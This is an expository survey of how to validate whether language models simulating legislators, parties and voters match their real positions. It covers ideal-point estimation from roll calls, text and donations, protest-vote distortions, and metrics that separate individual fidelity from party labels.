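# Validating whether language models faithfully represent the positions of political constituencies

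## What it means for a model to represent a political group

A language model represents a political group when someone uses the model's output in place of the group's own votes, statements or survey answers. On request, a model will produce a senator's likely vote, a party's likely line on a tax bill, or the survey answers of a thousand imaginary Republicans. This output takes little effort to generate and is nearly always plausible, but it may not match the group's real positions. Researchers can check this against records of what politicians and voters did and said.

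Researchers usually get a model to represent a political group with a persona prompt, an instruction telling the model whom to act as. The prompt can be as short as a name and an office. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) used a fuller prompt that gave each member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the alliance of national parties with which the member sits). They added speeches from the debate, with the names removed, and asked the model to vote for, vote against or abstain. They repeated this for 710 politicians and 47 votes to simulate the parliament. For ordinary voters, the prompt lists attributes such as party, age, race and education. Researchers call polling many such personas silicon sampling.

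### Legislators, parties and voters

A political constituency, in the broad sense meant here, is any group whose positions a model is used to represent. The groups researchers have studied differ in what a model would have to match to represent them faithfully.

Legislators are few, and a simulated legislator can be compared with the large public record of one real counterpart. In a roll-call vote, the chamber records each member's choice by name. Political scientists use many such votes to estimate a member's ideal point, a number (or pair of numbers) that places the member in a policy space. But votes are imperfect evidence of what a member wants. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, suggest that some members vote with their leaders against their own policy preference when they already know the outcome.

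A party as an organisation is a single actor, with a manifesto, a leadership and a position on each bill. A model can attribute the wrong position to the party or overstate how extreme its position is. It can misrepresent disagreements within the party only when someone asks about the members.

Surveys are almost the only record of what a party's millions of voters think. Simulated voters have to match the distribution of supporters' answers, meaning the share who choose each one, but not particular people. People who share a political label disagree a great deal. Using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that political views account for about 10% of the variation in people's answers about gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. A simulated electorate would be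 badly wrong if everyone with the same label gave the same answer to each question, even if that answer were the most common one among them in reality.

### Rating, reading and acting

"Where does this senator stand?" can go to a model in several forms, and the forms are different tasks.

In rating, the user names a political actor and asks the model for a judgement, such as a number on a left-right scale, which of two senators is more conservative, or what percentage of Democrats would agree with a statement. The model answers as an outside observer. Its correct answers come from its training text, which may include published scores for a well-known politician.

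In reading, the user gives the model a speech, a manifesto or a batch of posts and asks it to score the position expressed there. The evidence is in the prompt, so the task makes sense even for a politician who barely appeared in the training text. One congressional office's tool depends on reading. According to VTDigger's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (2026), the staff of Representative Jake Auchincloss built a bot to keep track of his positions and fed it all his public writing.

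In acting, the model votes, writes a post or fills in a questionnaire as the persona, and the researcher then infers the position from that behaviour, much as one would for a real person.

A good result on one of these tasks does not show that the model "understands" the group or will do well on the others. Suppose 60% of a party's supporters favour a policy. A model that writes "60% in favour, 40% against" has described them correctly. But if the same model is asked a thousand times to answer as one supporter, and gives the most likely answer each time, all thousand answers will be in favour. To represent the supporters who are against, the answers would have to vary between personas in the right proportion, and an accurate description does not guarantee that they will.

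*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) called this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured it on the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions. They compared the percentages a model writes down for a group with the probabilities it assigns to each option when answering as a typical member. The most likely answer differed on 37% of questions, averaged over three models. Entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over the options, averaged 0.77 for real respondents, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the written percentages, and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the probabilities assigned when answering as a typical member.

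More telling, to my mind the reader's most useful evidence here, is a comparison of training stages.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey to models before and after their training as assistants. Assistant training generally improved the models' estimates of how a group answers but worsened their answers as members of the group. The largest assistant model they tested on both tasks, from the open Olmo family, put 18.5% of answers under the wrong option when estimating and 42.7% when answering as group members. Its counterpart without assistant training put 22.3% and 27.4% under the wrong option. If the same training can improve one task and worsen the other, a model's score on either is a poor guide to its score on the other.

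A model can express plausible opinions for a group and still fail to reproduce how those opinions change. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared 526 American voters, surveyed before and after an event with balanced policy briefings, with matching personas given the same briefings. The real voters became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The personas of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, became more hostile by 0.50 points, although their opinions beforehand had been plausible. The voters also met for discussion, which may account for part of the difference, but a variant in which personas saw each other's replies gave similar results. In a related finding, *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that its best model scored 0.847 at judging the direction of effects on human behaviour but 0.453 at reproducing them in simulation.

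A model that does well at acting will not necessarily do well at rating or reading. In a disciplined party, a simulated legislator who always votes with the party will match most real votes, and a one-line program could do this without any information about where the member stands. Reading is easier than writing in one respect, because a model that scores a speech is given the text, while a model that writes one has to supply the positions.

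### Position, extremity and within-party spread

Position is an actor's place on a scale, such as one from −100 (far left) to 100 (far right). Extremity is the distance from the centre in either direction. Within-party spread is how much the members or supporters of one party differ from each other, usually measured as a standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the party's mean.

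Extremity can be calculated from position, but it is worth checking separately. A model that places a party at −60 instead of −30 and its rival at 60 instead of 30 has both on the correct side and in the correct order, but doubles the distance between them.

Two failures correspond to these properties. In flattening, simulated members of a group differ from each other less than real members do. Caricature exaggerates the group's typical position or a trait that sets it apart. An invented political party with five members shows how flattening and caricature differ and combine.

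| | Real party | Flattened copy | Exaggerated copy | Flattened and exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 34 | 35 | 59 |
| Ben | 30 | 38 | 55 | 63 |
| Cara | 40 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| Dov | 50 | 42 | 75 | 67 |
| Eve | 70 | 46 | 95 | 71 |
| Mean position | 40 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

The flattened copy has exactly the right party mean, so comparing means alone would not reveal its error. The exaggerated copy keeps every difference between members but moves all five outward by 25 points. All the copies preserve the order from Ana to Eve, and each correlates perfectly with the real positions.

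These faults change vote counts. If an amendment attracts only members to the right of 60, Eve alone supports it in the real party. It gets no votes in the flattened copy, three in the exaggerated copy, and four out of five in the copy with both faults. Testing one member at a time would not reveal which fault a copy has. Ana's real position is 10, but she lands at 34 in the flattened copy and 35 in the exaggerated one.

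*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats the mean and the variance of simulated behaviour as separate checks. In its example, a model reproduced the most popular human choices but produced the rarer ones much less often than people do, so it flattened the variation around a correct centre. Chen and colleagues merge the two checks into one measure, the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains, which is harder to interpret. If the five-member party has a mirror-image rival on the left, party explains 80% of the variation in real positions. The share rises to 99% if both parties are flattened and to 91% if both are exaggerated, so a share that is too high indicates an error but doesn't distinguish flattening from exaggeration.

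Authors also use these terms differently. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, use "flattening" for shrinking differences between countries, which is closer to the opposite of caricature than to a loss of variety inside a group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) uses "flattening" for that loss of variety and pairs it with "misportrayal". *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains misportrayal as a model's tendency to give an outsider's picture of a group instead of its members' own. This is broader than caricature because an outsider's picture can be wrong without being exaggerated.

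### Who uses the simulations, and what errors cost

*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Republican strategists preparing for the midterm elections polled simulated voters from the company Aaru about candidates and President Trump's handling of issues. They also used the simulated voters to predict how real voters would respond to advertisements. The strategists valued the speed and the price. Aaru's cofounder Ned Koh tells clients not to trust the model, according to *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026).

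A campaign that believes a wrong simulation may spend its money in the wrong state or on the wrong people. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, reported in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* that simulated voters missed the margins in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Flattening can also mislead a campaign. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that models reproduce average behaviour well and outliers badly, and that outliers matter in politics because they influence other people. Novelli would let a party use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. Caricature would be a particular danger in that decision because it makes possible partners look further apart than they are.

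Sometimes the harm falls on other people. Key (2026) recounts in *It's kind of like magic* that Axios published an Aaru figure on trust in doctors and nurses, at first without telling readers that it came from a simulation. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data regulator tested chatbots as voting advisers and found that they recommended one of the same two parties in 56% of cases, although 15 parties held seats in parliament (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). A voter who follows such advice may support a party that poorly matches their views, and the parties that the chatbots leave out lose votes.

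Helm and colleagues propose using simulated members of Congress to estimate which senators are likely to break with their party on a bill, so that lobbyists and activists know whom to contact. Suppose a bill in the invented party's chamber loses the votes of every member to the left of 20. Ana is the person to contact, but in all three copies she votes with everyone else, so none of them would identify her.

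## How ideal points are estimated from votes and from text

Researchers cannot directly observe a senator's position on a left-right scale, so they infer it, usually from roll-call votes. To do so, they assume a simple theory of why legislators vote as they do. When the theory fails, the estimated position is wrong, and a language model that represents the senator's position correctly will look mistaken when compared with the estimate.

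### From a position to a vote

The spatial model of voting treats policies as points on a line. A legislator's ideal point, x, is the policy they would like best. A bill offers a choice between two other points: y, the policy that will hold if the bill passes, and n, the policy that will hold if it fails, which is usually the status quo. The legislator's utility, a number for how much they like an outcome, falls as the outcome gets further from x. In the most common version it falls with the square of the distance:

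utility of yea = −(x − y)² + random error

utility of nay = −(x − n)² + random error

The random error covers everything the line leaves out, such as a factory in the district or a favour owed to a colleague. The legislator votes yea if yea has the higher utility.

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, set out the next step. Subtract the utility of nay from the utility of yea, and the x² terms cancel. What remains is 2(y − n)x − (y² − n²), plus error. The probability of a yea vote is then

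P(yea) = F(b·x − a)

where b = 2(y − n)/σ, a = (y² − n²)/σ, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. F is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It is the cumulative normal curve if the errors are normal and the logistic curve if they are logistic. Luque and Sosa (2022), in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, a review of these methods, report that on one dimension the two curves give similar results apart from the scale.

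Exam designers use the same formula and call it item response theory. For them, x is a pupil's ability, a reflects how hard a question is, and b is how well the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. For a bill, b measures how sharply the vote divides left from right. Its sign shows which side favours yea, and a value near zero means a member's position has almost no bearing on how they vote.

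Suppose a tax bill would move policy from −0.2 to 0.6, and σ is 0.8. Then b = 2 and a = 0.4. Under the normal curve, three invented legislators would vote as follows.

| Legislator | Ideal point | Utility of yea, before error | Utility of nay, before error | b·x − a | P(yea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | −0.6 | −1.44 | −0.16 | −1.6 | 5% |
| Max | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Rosa | 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.81 | 1.0 | 84% |

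The point of indifference is 0.2, halfway between the two policies. Max's ideal point is just to the right of it, so his vote is not much more predictable than a coin toss.

Estimation reverses this calculation. The researcher starts with only the recorded votes and looks for the values of x for every legislator, and of a and b for every bill, that together make those votes as probable as possible. The algorithm that Seo and colleagues use holds the bills' values fixed while it updates the legislators' values, then holds the legislators' values fixed while it updates the bills' values, and repeats until the values stop changing.

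A unanimous vote carries almost no information about members' positions, and a vote that splits the chamber exactly along party lines reveals little beyond party membership. Estimates of members' positions within a party therefore depend mostly on votes that divide the party, which may be few in a disciplined chamber.

### NOMINATE and IDEAL

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, the best-known family of these methods, in the 1980s. It follows the same logic with a different utility curve. In outline, the utility of an outcome at distance d from the ideal point is proportional to exp(−d²/2), plus random error, with a weight on each dimension if there is more than one. The curve is bell-shaped, with its peak at the ideal point, and flattens towards zero far from it.

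The shape matters for members far from both outcomes. On the tax bill, the bell curve gives Rosa a utility of 0.995 for yea and 0.667 for nay, a gap of 0.33. A member at 3 gets 0.056 and 0.006, a gap of only 0.05, and is therefore close to indifferent. With squared distance, the gap would grow from 0.80 for Rosa to 4.48 for the member at 3, who would almost certainly vote yea. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, point out that this is why NOMINATE can accommodate an odd vote by an extreme member more easily than the squared-distance model can.

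W-NOMINATE estimates positions from one legislature at a time, so its scores for two different Congresses are on separate scales. DW-NOMINATE estimates many Congresses together, using members who served in several of them to link the scales, and allows a member's position to drift over a career. It gives each member two coordinates. The first corresponds roughly to economic left and right and is what people usually mean by a DW-NOMINATE score. Voteview's *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* publishes the scores and updates them as Congress votes, so a sitting member's score can change after a study has used it.

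IDEAL, the Bayesian alternative, uses squared distance. The researcher starts with a prior distribution for each member's position, then uses simulation to estimate a range of plausible positions given the votes. These ranges are useful for validation because they show when the order of two senators is uncertain. If their ranges overlap heavily, a language model that reverses their estimated order has not made a demonstrable mistake. Luque and Sosa also consider IDEAL easier to extend, and list versions for positions that change over time and for informative abstentions.

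Different methods can give very different estimates for the same politician. In *Text-Based Ideal Points*, Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020) fitted a one-dimensional item-response model to the votes of the 114th Senate (2015–2017). Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, ranked as the 17th most liberal senator. In DW-NOMINATE, he ranks as the third most extreme member of the Democratic caucus. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from DW-NOMINATE's use of a second dimension and votes from other Congresses.

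### Positions from words

Legislative votes exist only for people who hold a seat, and each vote records only a yes or no. Vafa and colleagues wanted to estimate positions for anyone who writes or speaks about politics. Their text-based ideal point model builds on the idea of framing, in which politicians on different sides choose different words for the same subject. For example, when discussing abortion, a conservative is more likely to use the word "unborn" and a liberal is more likely to use "choice".

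The model treats each speech as a mixture of topics. It predicts how often a word will appear by adding up, over the topics,

(how much the speech is about the topic) × (how common the word is in that topic) × exp(x·η)

where x is the author's ideal point and η is the word's political lean within the topic. For a neutral word η is zero, the last factor is 1, and the author's position makes no difference. Suppose that a speech on guns would contain the word "constitutional" twice if its author stood at 0, and that η for the word is 0.7. An author at 1 would use it about four times, and an author at −1 about once.

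The algorithm estimates all the quantities on the right-hand side (the topics, the leans and the positions) together, using only word counts and the authors' identities. Vafa and colleagues applied it to 19,009 speeches by 99 members of the 114th Senate and set the number of topics to 50. One topic was about guns. Its prominent terms included "gun violence" and "background checks" at the liberal end, and "constitutional rights" and "due process" at the conservative end.

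The resulting positions had a correlation of 0.88 with positions from the same senators' votes. For 209,779 tweets, the correlation was 0.94. Both correlations are high for a method that uses neither votes nor party labels, but they were calculated over all senators together, so a method that did little more than separate the two parties would also score high. On labelled debates from the 111th Senate, the text-based model reached 0.79, and two earlier word-count methods scored lower. Wordfish, which treats all the text as being about one issue, reached 0.47, and Wordshoal, which needs a human label for each debate, reached 0.61.

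The method also works without votes. It placed 19 candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a scale based on their tweets, with Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders at one end and Steve Bullock and John Delaney at the other, which matches their reputations.

Word counts miss what a speaker says about a subject. Senator Jeff Sessions was a conservative by his votes but scored as a moderate by his speeches. One of the speeches that did most to move his score towards the centre was an attack on DACA, an Obama-era programme for immigrants who arrived as children. Liberals mention DACA far more than conservatives do, so mentioning it made Sessions look more moderate even though he opposed it. Senator Deb Fischer was the 11th most extreme senator by votes but only the 43rd by tweets, because she posted about equal pay for women. Her tweets may reflect a real difference in emphasis,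 and it is hard to say which score is better.

Words can also correlate with politics for nonpolitical reasons. Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, gives the example of "y'all". Southerners use it more and are on average more conservative, so a word-count method could treat it as a conservative word. Vafa and colleagues removed the names of cities and states for a related reason. To avoid the problem, Burnham has a language model label each document's stance and then fits an item-response model to the labels.

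O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, note that word counts separate Republicans from each other less well than they separate Democrats. They suspect this is because Republicans use fewer words with an obvious ideological slant. A low correlation between a language model's scores and text-based scores is therefore weaker evidence against the model among Republicans than among Democrats.

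### Donations and expert surveys

The political scientist Adam Bonica developed CFscores, which are estimates of political positions based on campaign contributions. He assumed that donors tend to give to candidates whose views are close to their own, so two candidates with many donors in common probably hold similar positions. The scores cover challengers and first-time candidates, who have no voting record.

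Donors also give for access, out of friendship or to back a likely winner, so donation-based scores may not measure more than party. *Are Donation-Based Measures of Ideology Valid Predictors of Individual-Level Policy Preferences?* (Bonica 2019) compared donors' scores with their survey answers on a wide range of policies. The scores distinguished donors of the same party from each other, and improved on party alone by about as much as roll-call scaling does in legislatures. This is good evidence about donors, but less direct evidence about the candidates who receive their money.

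The usual benchmark for the positions of parties as organisations is an expert survey, in which political scientists who study a country place its parties on numbered scales. Expert surveys suit countries where legislators nearly always vote with their party, since votes there contain little information about policy. Experts can judge a manifesto, a coalition deal and a leader's speeches together, but they also know the party's reputation. A language model's training text contains that reputation too, so the model's placements may agree with the experts' because both reflect it.

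### A scale without a fixed zero or unit

The formula P(yea) = F(b·x − a) does not determine where zero is, how long a unit is, or which end of the scale is positive. Doubling every legislator's x and halving every bill's b leaves b·x unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability. On the tax bill, the three legislators would move to −1.2, 0.6 and 1.4, b would fall from 2 to 1, and the probabilities would still be 5%, 58% and 84%. Adding 1 to every original x and raising a from 0.4 to 2.4 would also leave them unchanged, as would reversing the signs of x and b. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by requiring the positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and making the Republican end positive.

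An ideal point of −0.4 therefore doesn't measure how left-wing someone is in absolute terms. If a language model rates a senator at −8 on a scale from −10 to 10 and DW-NOMINATE places the senator at −0.4, nobody can tell from the two numbers whether the model has exaggerated the senator's position. Correlation avoids this problem because it ignores origin and unit, but that is also why the exaggerated copy of the five-member party correlated perfectly with the real one.

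To compare how extreme two sets of scores are, researchers need an anchor that both share, such as a set of common bills. They can have the simulated legislators vote on real bills, keep a and b at the values estimated from the real chamber, and solve for the simulated positions. The simulated positions are then in the same units as the real ones. When two groups, such as legislators and citizens, have never voted on the same things, researchers need a bridging assumption, for example that a survey question and a bill measure the same attitude.

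Even with a sound bridge, comparisons between voters' and legislators' ideal points can be hard to interpret. Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* cites the political scientist David Broockman's argument that such comparisons may measure how consistent people's beliefs are instead of how far apart people stand. A voter who wants open borders and a total ban on abortion holds strong views from opposite sides, and comes out near the middle. Legislators tend to take the same side across issues, so they come out further from the centre. A simulated voter who is too consistent would look too extreme, even if no single answer was more extreme than real voters' answers.

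### Party leaders and the agenda

An ideal point summarises how someone voted, whatever their reasons. According to Matsusaka, the scores may reflect constituents' opinions, the wish for re-election and pressure from party leaders as well as ideology. Some findings support reading the scores as ideology. Legislators' positions are fairly stable over their careers and change little when their constituencies change. Senators from the same state often have quite different scores, and a member's score can also differ from that of a successor from the same party.

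It is hard to tell how much of a voting record reflects party pressure. James Snyder and Tim Groseclose proposed looking at close votes, since leaders have the most reason to pressure members when the result is in doubt. Matsusaka applied the idea to state legislatures. He found that legislators whose ideology conflicted with opinion in their district voted with the district much less often when the roll call was close, which is consistent with party pressure. The pattern was weaker and less consistent in regressions with further controls, and he treats it as suggestive.

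Leaders also influence the record by deciding what comes to a vote. Fowler and Lewis recount that in the 58th Congress (1903–1904), Speaker Joseph Cannon made himself chair of the Rules Committee and effectively blocked any debate, vote or amendment he did not approve of. If leaders bring forward only bills that unite their party, its internal disagreements don't appear in the roll calls, and vote-based scores may understate how much its members differ. A language model that reproduced the members' real disagreements would then seem to overstate them.

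Outside the United States, researchers may have very few roll calls to work with. Luque and Sosa's survey of Latin American research lists one study of Uruguay's upper house that had 125 roll calls from 1985 to 2005.

### When the left wing votes with the right

The best-documented failure of vote-based scores involves members who vote against their party because a bill does not go far enough for them. In the formula, the probability of a yea either rises or falls steadily from left to right, depending on the sign of b, so a left-wing member who joins the Republicans in voting no on a Democratic bill counts as having cast a conservative vote.

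Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib entered the House in 2019 and are among its most outspoken progressives. That year they were the only Democrats to vote against an emergency spending bill for the border crisis, alongside all but three Republicans. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) lists this and a dozen similar votes from the same Congress. It also ranks the 58 first-term Democrats who have NOMINATE scores, with the most liberal score first. Pressley is 17th, Ocasio-Cortez 29th, Omar 33rd and Tlaib 34th. Lauren Underwood, who voted with the party on all 13 votes, is third.

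Thirteen defections can outweigh hundreds of loyal votes because a vote that is nearly impossible under the model lowers the likelihood far more than an expected vote raises it. Suppose the probability of siding with the Republicans on a bill is F(5x), where x is the member's position and F is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 0.13% for a Democrat at −0.6 and 6.7% for one at −0.3. Moving a defector's estimated position from −0.6 to −0.3 makes the defecting vote about 49 times more probable, but makes each loyal vote on such a bill only about 7% less probable. One defection can therefore outweigh as many as 57 loyal votes on such bills.

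Fowler and Lewis changed the model to allow for protest votes. When at least 90% of the majority party votes yea, they give each of its members an individual probability, ρ, of voting nay regardless of position. The probability of a yea becomes (1 − ρ)·F(b·x − a). In the 117th Congress (2021–2022), the standard item-response model ranks the six members of the progressive group known as the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. Fowler and Lewis's model ranks them among the seven most liberal. Jared Golden, who breaks with his party from the right, is the most moderate Democrat under both models.

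The new model was designed to place the Squad on the left, so the fact that it does is not strong evidence for the model. A comparison with CFscores, which are not based on votes, is a better test. Within the majority party, the adjusted scores correlated more strongly with CFscores than the standard scores did in 20 of the 21 Congresses for which CFscores exist.

Republicans have done the same thing. In the 118th Congress, a group of conservatives repeatedly refused to support Kevin McCarthy for Speaker. Coding the 15 ballots as votes for or against McCarthy makes these conservatives look more liberal than they are.

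Seo and colleagues let any single vote deviate from the model's pattern, but penalize each exception to keep the number small. Their method places Ocasio-Cortez in the progressive wing of House Democrats in the 116th Congress, whereas NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than 69% of them. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) lets the probability of a yes vote fall at both ends of the ideological scale. The two extremes can then vote together against the middle, as when three Democrats joined every Republican in opposing a House resolution.

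Fowler and Lewis estimate that fewer than one in 500 roll-call votes are protest votes, and they expect the correction to make only a modest difference in most applications. But the errors these votes cause are concentrated in recent Congresses and affect famous politicians, whom researchers are particularly likely to ask a language model about. A model that correctly places Ocasio-Cortez on the left edge of her party is penalised when it is compared with the standard scores. Anyone validating a model against those scores should check which politicians the largest disagreements involve, and preferably repeat the comparison with adjusted scores.

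### Legislators and their voters

Even accurate ideal points for legislators would not show what the people who elected them want. Matsusaka measured the difference directly, using referendums. In 23 American states, citizens can collect signatures to force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka found 33 laws challenged this way, in 10 states from 2000 to 2022, that had results by legislative district. He compared 4,192 votes by legislators on these laws with the majority vote in each legislator's district.

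Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They did so 92.9% of the time when their ideology agreed with the district's opinion, but only 27.9% of the time when the two conflicted, so they mostly followed their own ideology.

Judging by presidential votes, 88% of districts had the same general leaning as their legislator, so the conflicts seldom arose because a district had elected someone from the opposing side. But districts voted in line with that leaning on only 62% of the laws. For instance, a Republican district might favour a higher minimum wage while its Republican legislator voted against one.

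The legislators were also not simply misinformed. In 2000 Alaska's legislature allowed a form of wolf hunting that voters had banned by initiative less than four years earlier. The lower house passed the law 27 to 11, and voters then rejected it in 29 of the 40 house districts.

Because opponents had challenged all of these laws, the sample probably contains more conflict than ordinary legislation. Legislators voted with their districts 80% of the time on laws that voters upheld and 49% of the time on laws that voters repealed. Even the higher figure is too low to treat a legislator's vote as the district's opinion. A language model that predicts Republican legislators well may therefore be badly wrong about Republican voters.

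### How well the yardsticks agree inside a party

Scores from votes, donations and text agree closely across a whole chamber, mainly because they all separate Democrats from Republicans, but they agree much less within a party. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates’ Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, examined six measures of candidates' positions. The measures correlated highly with party but only modestly with one another within each party, and none predicted well how members vote compared with others in their own party. O'Hagan and Schein compared DW-NOMINATE, CFscores and text-based scores for the 114th Senate and also found that every pair of methods agreed less within a party than across the chamber.

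CFscores, which are estimated from donations, agree only weakly with votes. Fowler and Lewis found that correcting the votes brought the two closer together, so part of the error was in the votes, although researchers have often taken the weak agreement as a sign that donations are the poorer measure. Some of the disagreement may not be error at all, because what a politician says, how they vote and who funds their campaign are different things.

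Errors in the ideal-point estimates used as yardsticks limit how well any language model can score. Suppose two yardsticks each have a within-party correlation of 0.7 with members' true positions, and their errors are unrelated. The yardsticks will then have a within-party correlation of only 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) with each other. A model that reproduced every true position exactly would reach only 0.7 with either of them. A within-party correlation of 0.6 could therefore be close to the best possible result, although it would look mediocre for a whole chamber.

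A model could exceed this limit by reproducing a measure's errors as well as its information. This could happen through leakage, where the published DW-NOMINATE scores are in the model's training text. A model may be reproducing those scores if its within-party correlation is very high with DW-NOMINATE and much lower with CFscores. Ocasio-Cortez's placement provides one check, because DW-NOMINATE puts her among the moderates and a model that does the same probably learned it from those scores.

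## Which measures of agreement can tell a faithful simulation from a party label

In a polarised chamber, a model can agree closely with DW-NOMINATE without leaked scores, using little more than each member's party. Tausanovitch and Warshaw note that party alone can predict over 90% of the variation in recent roll-call voting. To learn whether a model represents individual members, researchers need tests that it cannot pass using party labels alone.

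### How far party alone goes

Suppose the benchmark describes a chamber with two parties of equal size, in which the Democrats' mean position is −0.45, the Republicans' is +0.45, and the standard deviation within each party is 0.15. These values are roughly realistic. According to Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025), about a quarter of House Republicans now score below +0.3, where higher scores are more conservative. In the example, about a sixth of Republicans would, if positions follow a bell curve.

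The variance of all positions together has two parts. The distance between the parties contributes 0.45², or 0.2025, and the differences inside them contribute 0.15², or 0.0225. Party therefore accounts for 90% of the total. If the model's scores have the same means and standard deviations as the benchmark, then

pooled correlation = 0.90 + 0.10 × within-party correlation

A model that puts members in the right party but scatters them at random around the party's mean has a within-party correlation of 0 and a pooled correlation of 0.90. A model that captures a good deal of information about individual members, with a within-party correlation of 0.77, has a pooled correlation of 0.98. Even a model that exactly reverses the order inside both parties, so that each party's moderates become its extremists, has a pooled correlation of 0.80.

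Leaving out the random scatter improves the score. If a model gives every Democrat −0.45 and every Republican +0.45, its correlation with the benchmark is 0.95. Most fields would consider that excellent agreement, even though the model assigns only one value to each party.

Published results fit this arithmetic. O'Hagan and Schein found a correlation of 0.97 across all senators, but 0.83 and 0.72 within the parties. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) reports 0.967 overall, but 0.838 and 0.649 within the parties.

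The remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each party, because a party label can't distinguish between members of the same party. Within-party correlations need careful interpretation, though, because the benchmarks themselves agree poorly within a party. The average correlation between Tausanovitch and Warshaw's six measures was only 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans. Senate parties are also small. With 45 senators, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.82, which is too wide to rank most models.

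### Measuring spread and extremity

Correlation also ignores scale within a party. A model can put every member in the right order, at the right relative distances, and still halve the party's spread. Its within-party correlation is 1 and its pooled correlation is 0.99, so it outscores a model that gets the spread right but puts some members in the wrong order. The table compares five invented models with the benchmark above.

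| Model | Pooled correlation | Within-party correlation | Ratio of standard deviations | Slope | Party gap | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party label only | 0.95 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Party label plus random scatter | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Imperfect order, right spread | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Perfect order, half the spread | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 97% |
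| Imperfect order, double the gap | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 97% |

The ratio of standard deviations divides the model's within-party spread by the benchmark's. A value below 1 indicates that the model flattens differences within the party. The ratio doesn't measure whether individual members are placed correctly, so random positions with the right spread get a perfect score.

The slope comes from regressing the model's scores on the benchmark's scores within one party. A slope of 0.5 means that a member who is 0.10 further right in the benchmark is, on average, only 0.05 further right in the model. The slope equals the within-party correlation multiplied by the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the benchmark's, so neither a party label nor random scatter can raise it above zero. But a low slope can result from compressed scores, members placed in the wrong order or errors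 in the benchmark, and researchers also need the correlation to tell these apart.

The party gap, the difference between the two party means, is the most direct check for caricature of the parties. Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, calculates it from NOMINATE scores for every Congress since 1879. He also calculates the share of members within 0.25 of zero, whom he counts as moderates. If positions in the example follow a bell curve, about 9% of the benchmark's members are moderates, but halving the spread reduces that share to 0.4%. A simulated chamber could therefore have the correct party means but almost no moderates.

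Lewis's other measure, overlap, is the share of both parties' members who are either Republicans to the left of the most conservative Democrat or Democrats to the right of the most liberal Republican. It is risky for validation because one misplaced member can change it a lot. For example, a single Democrat wrongly placed at +0.45 would put half the Republicans in the overlap.

The share of variance explained by party can be used even when the model's scores and the benchmark's are in different units but, as with the five-member party, it does not distinguish flattening from exaggeration. It is 97% for both of the last two models in the table. The party gap and the ratio of standard deviations do distinguish them, but only if the units match. O'Hagan and Schein's model sometimes used a scale from −5 to 5 and sometimes one from −10 to 10, so they rescaled each run to a mean of 0 and a standard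 deviation of 1. That is sensible for studying order, but it would give the two models in the table identical gaps and identical spreads. A researcher could then see that the spread was too small relative to the gap, but not whether the spread or the gap was wrong.

A simulation can also match a party's mean and standard deviation but get the shape of the distribution wrong. A party with two equal wings at 20 and 60, which might split, has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. So does a party with a solid centre, where three-quarters of members are at 40, an eighth at 0 and an eighth at 80.

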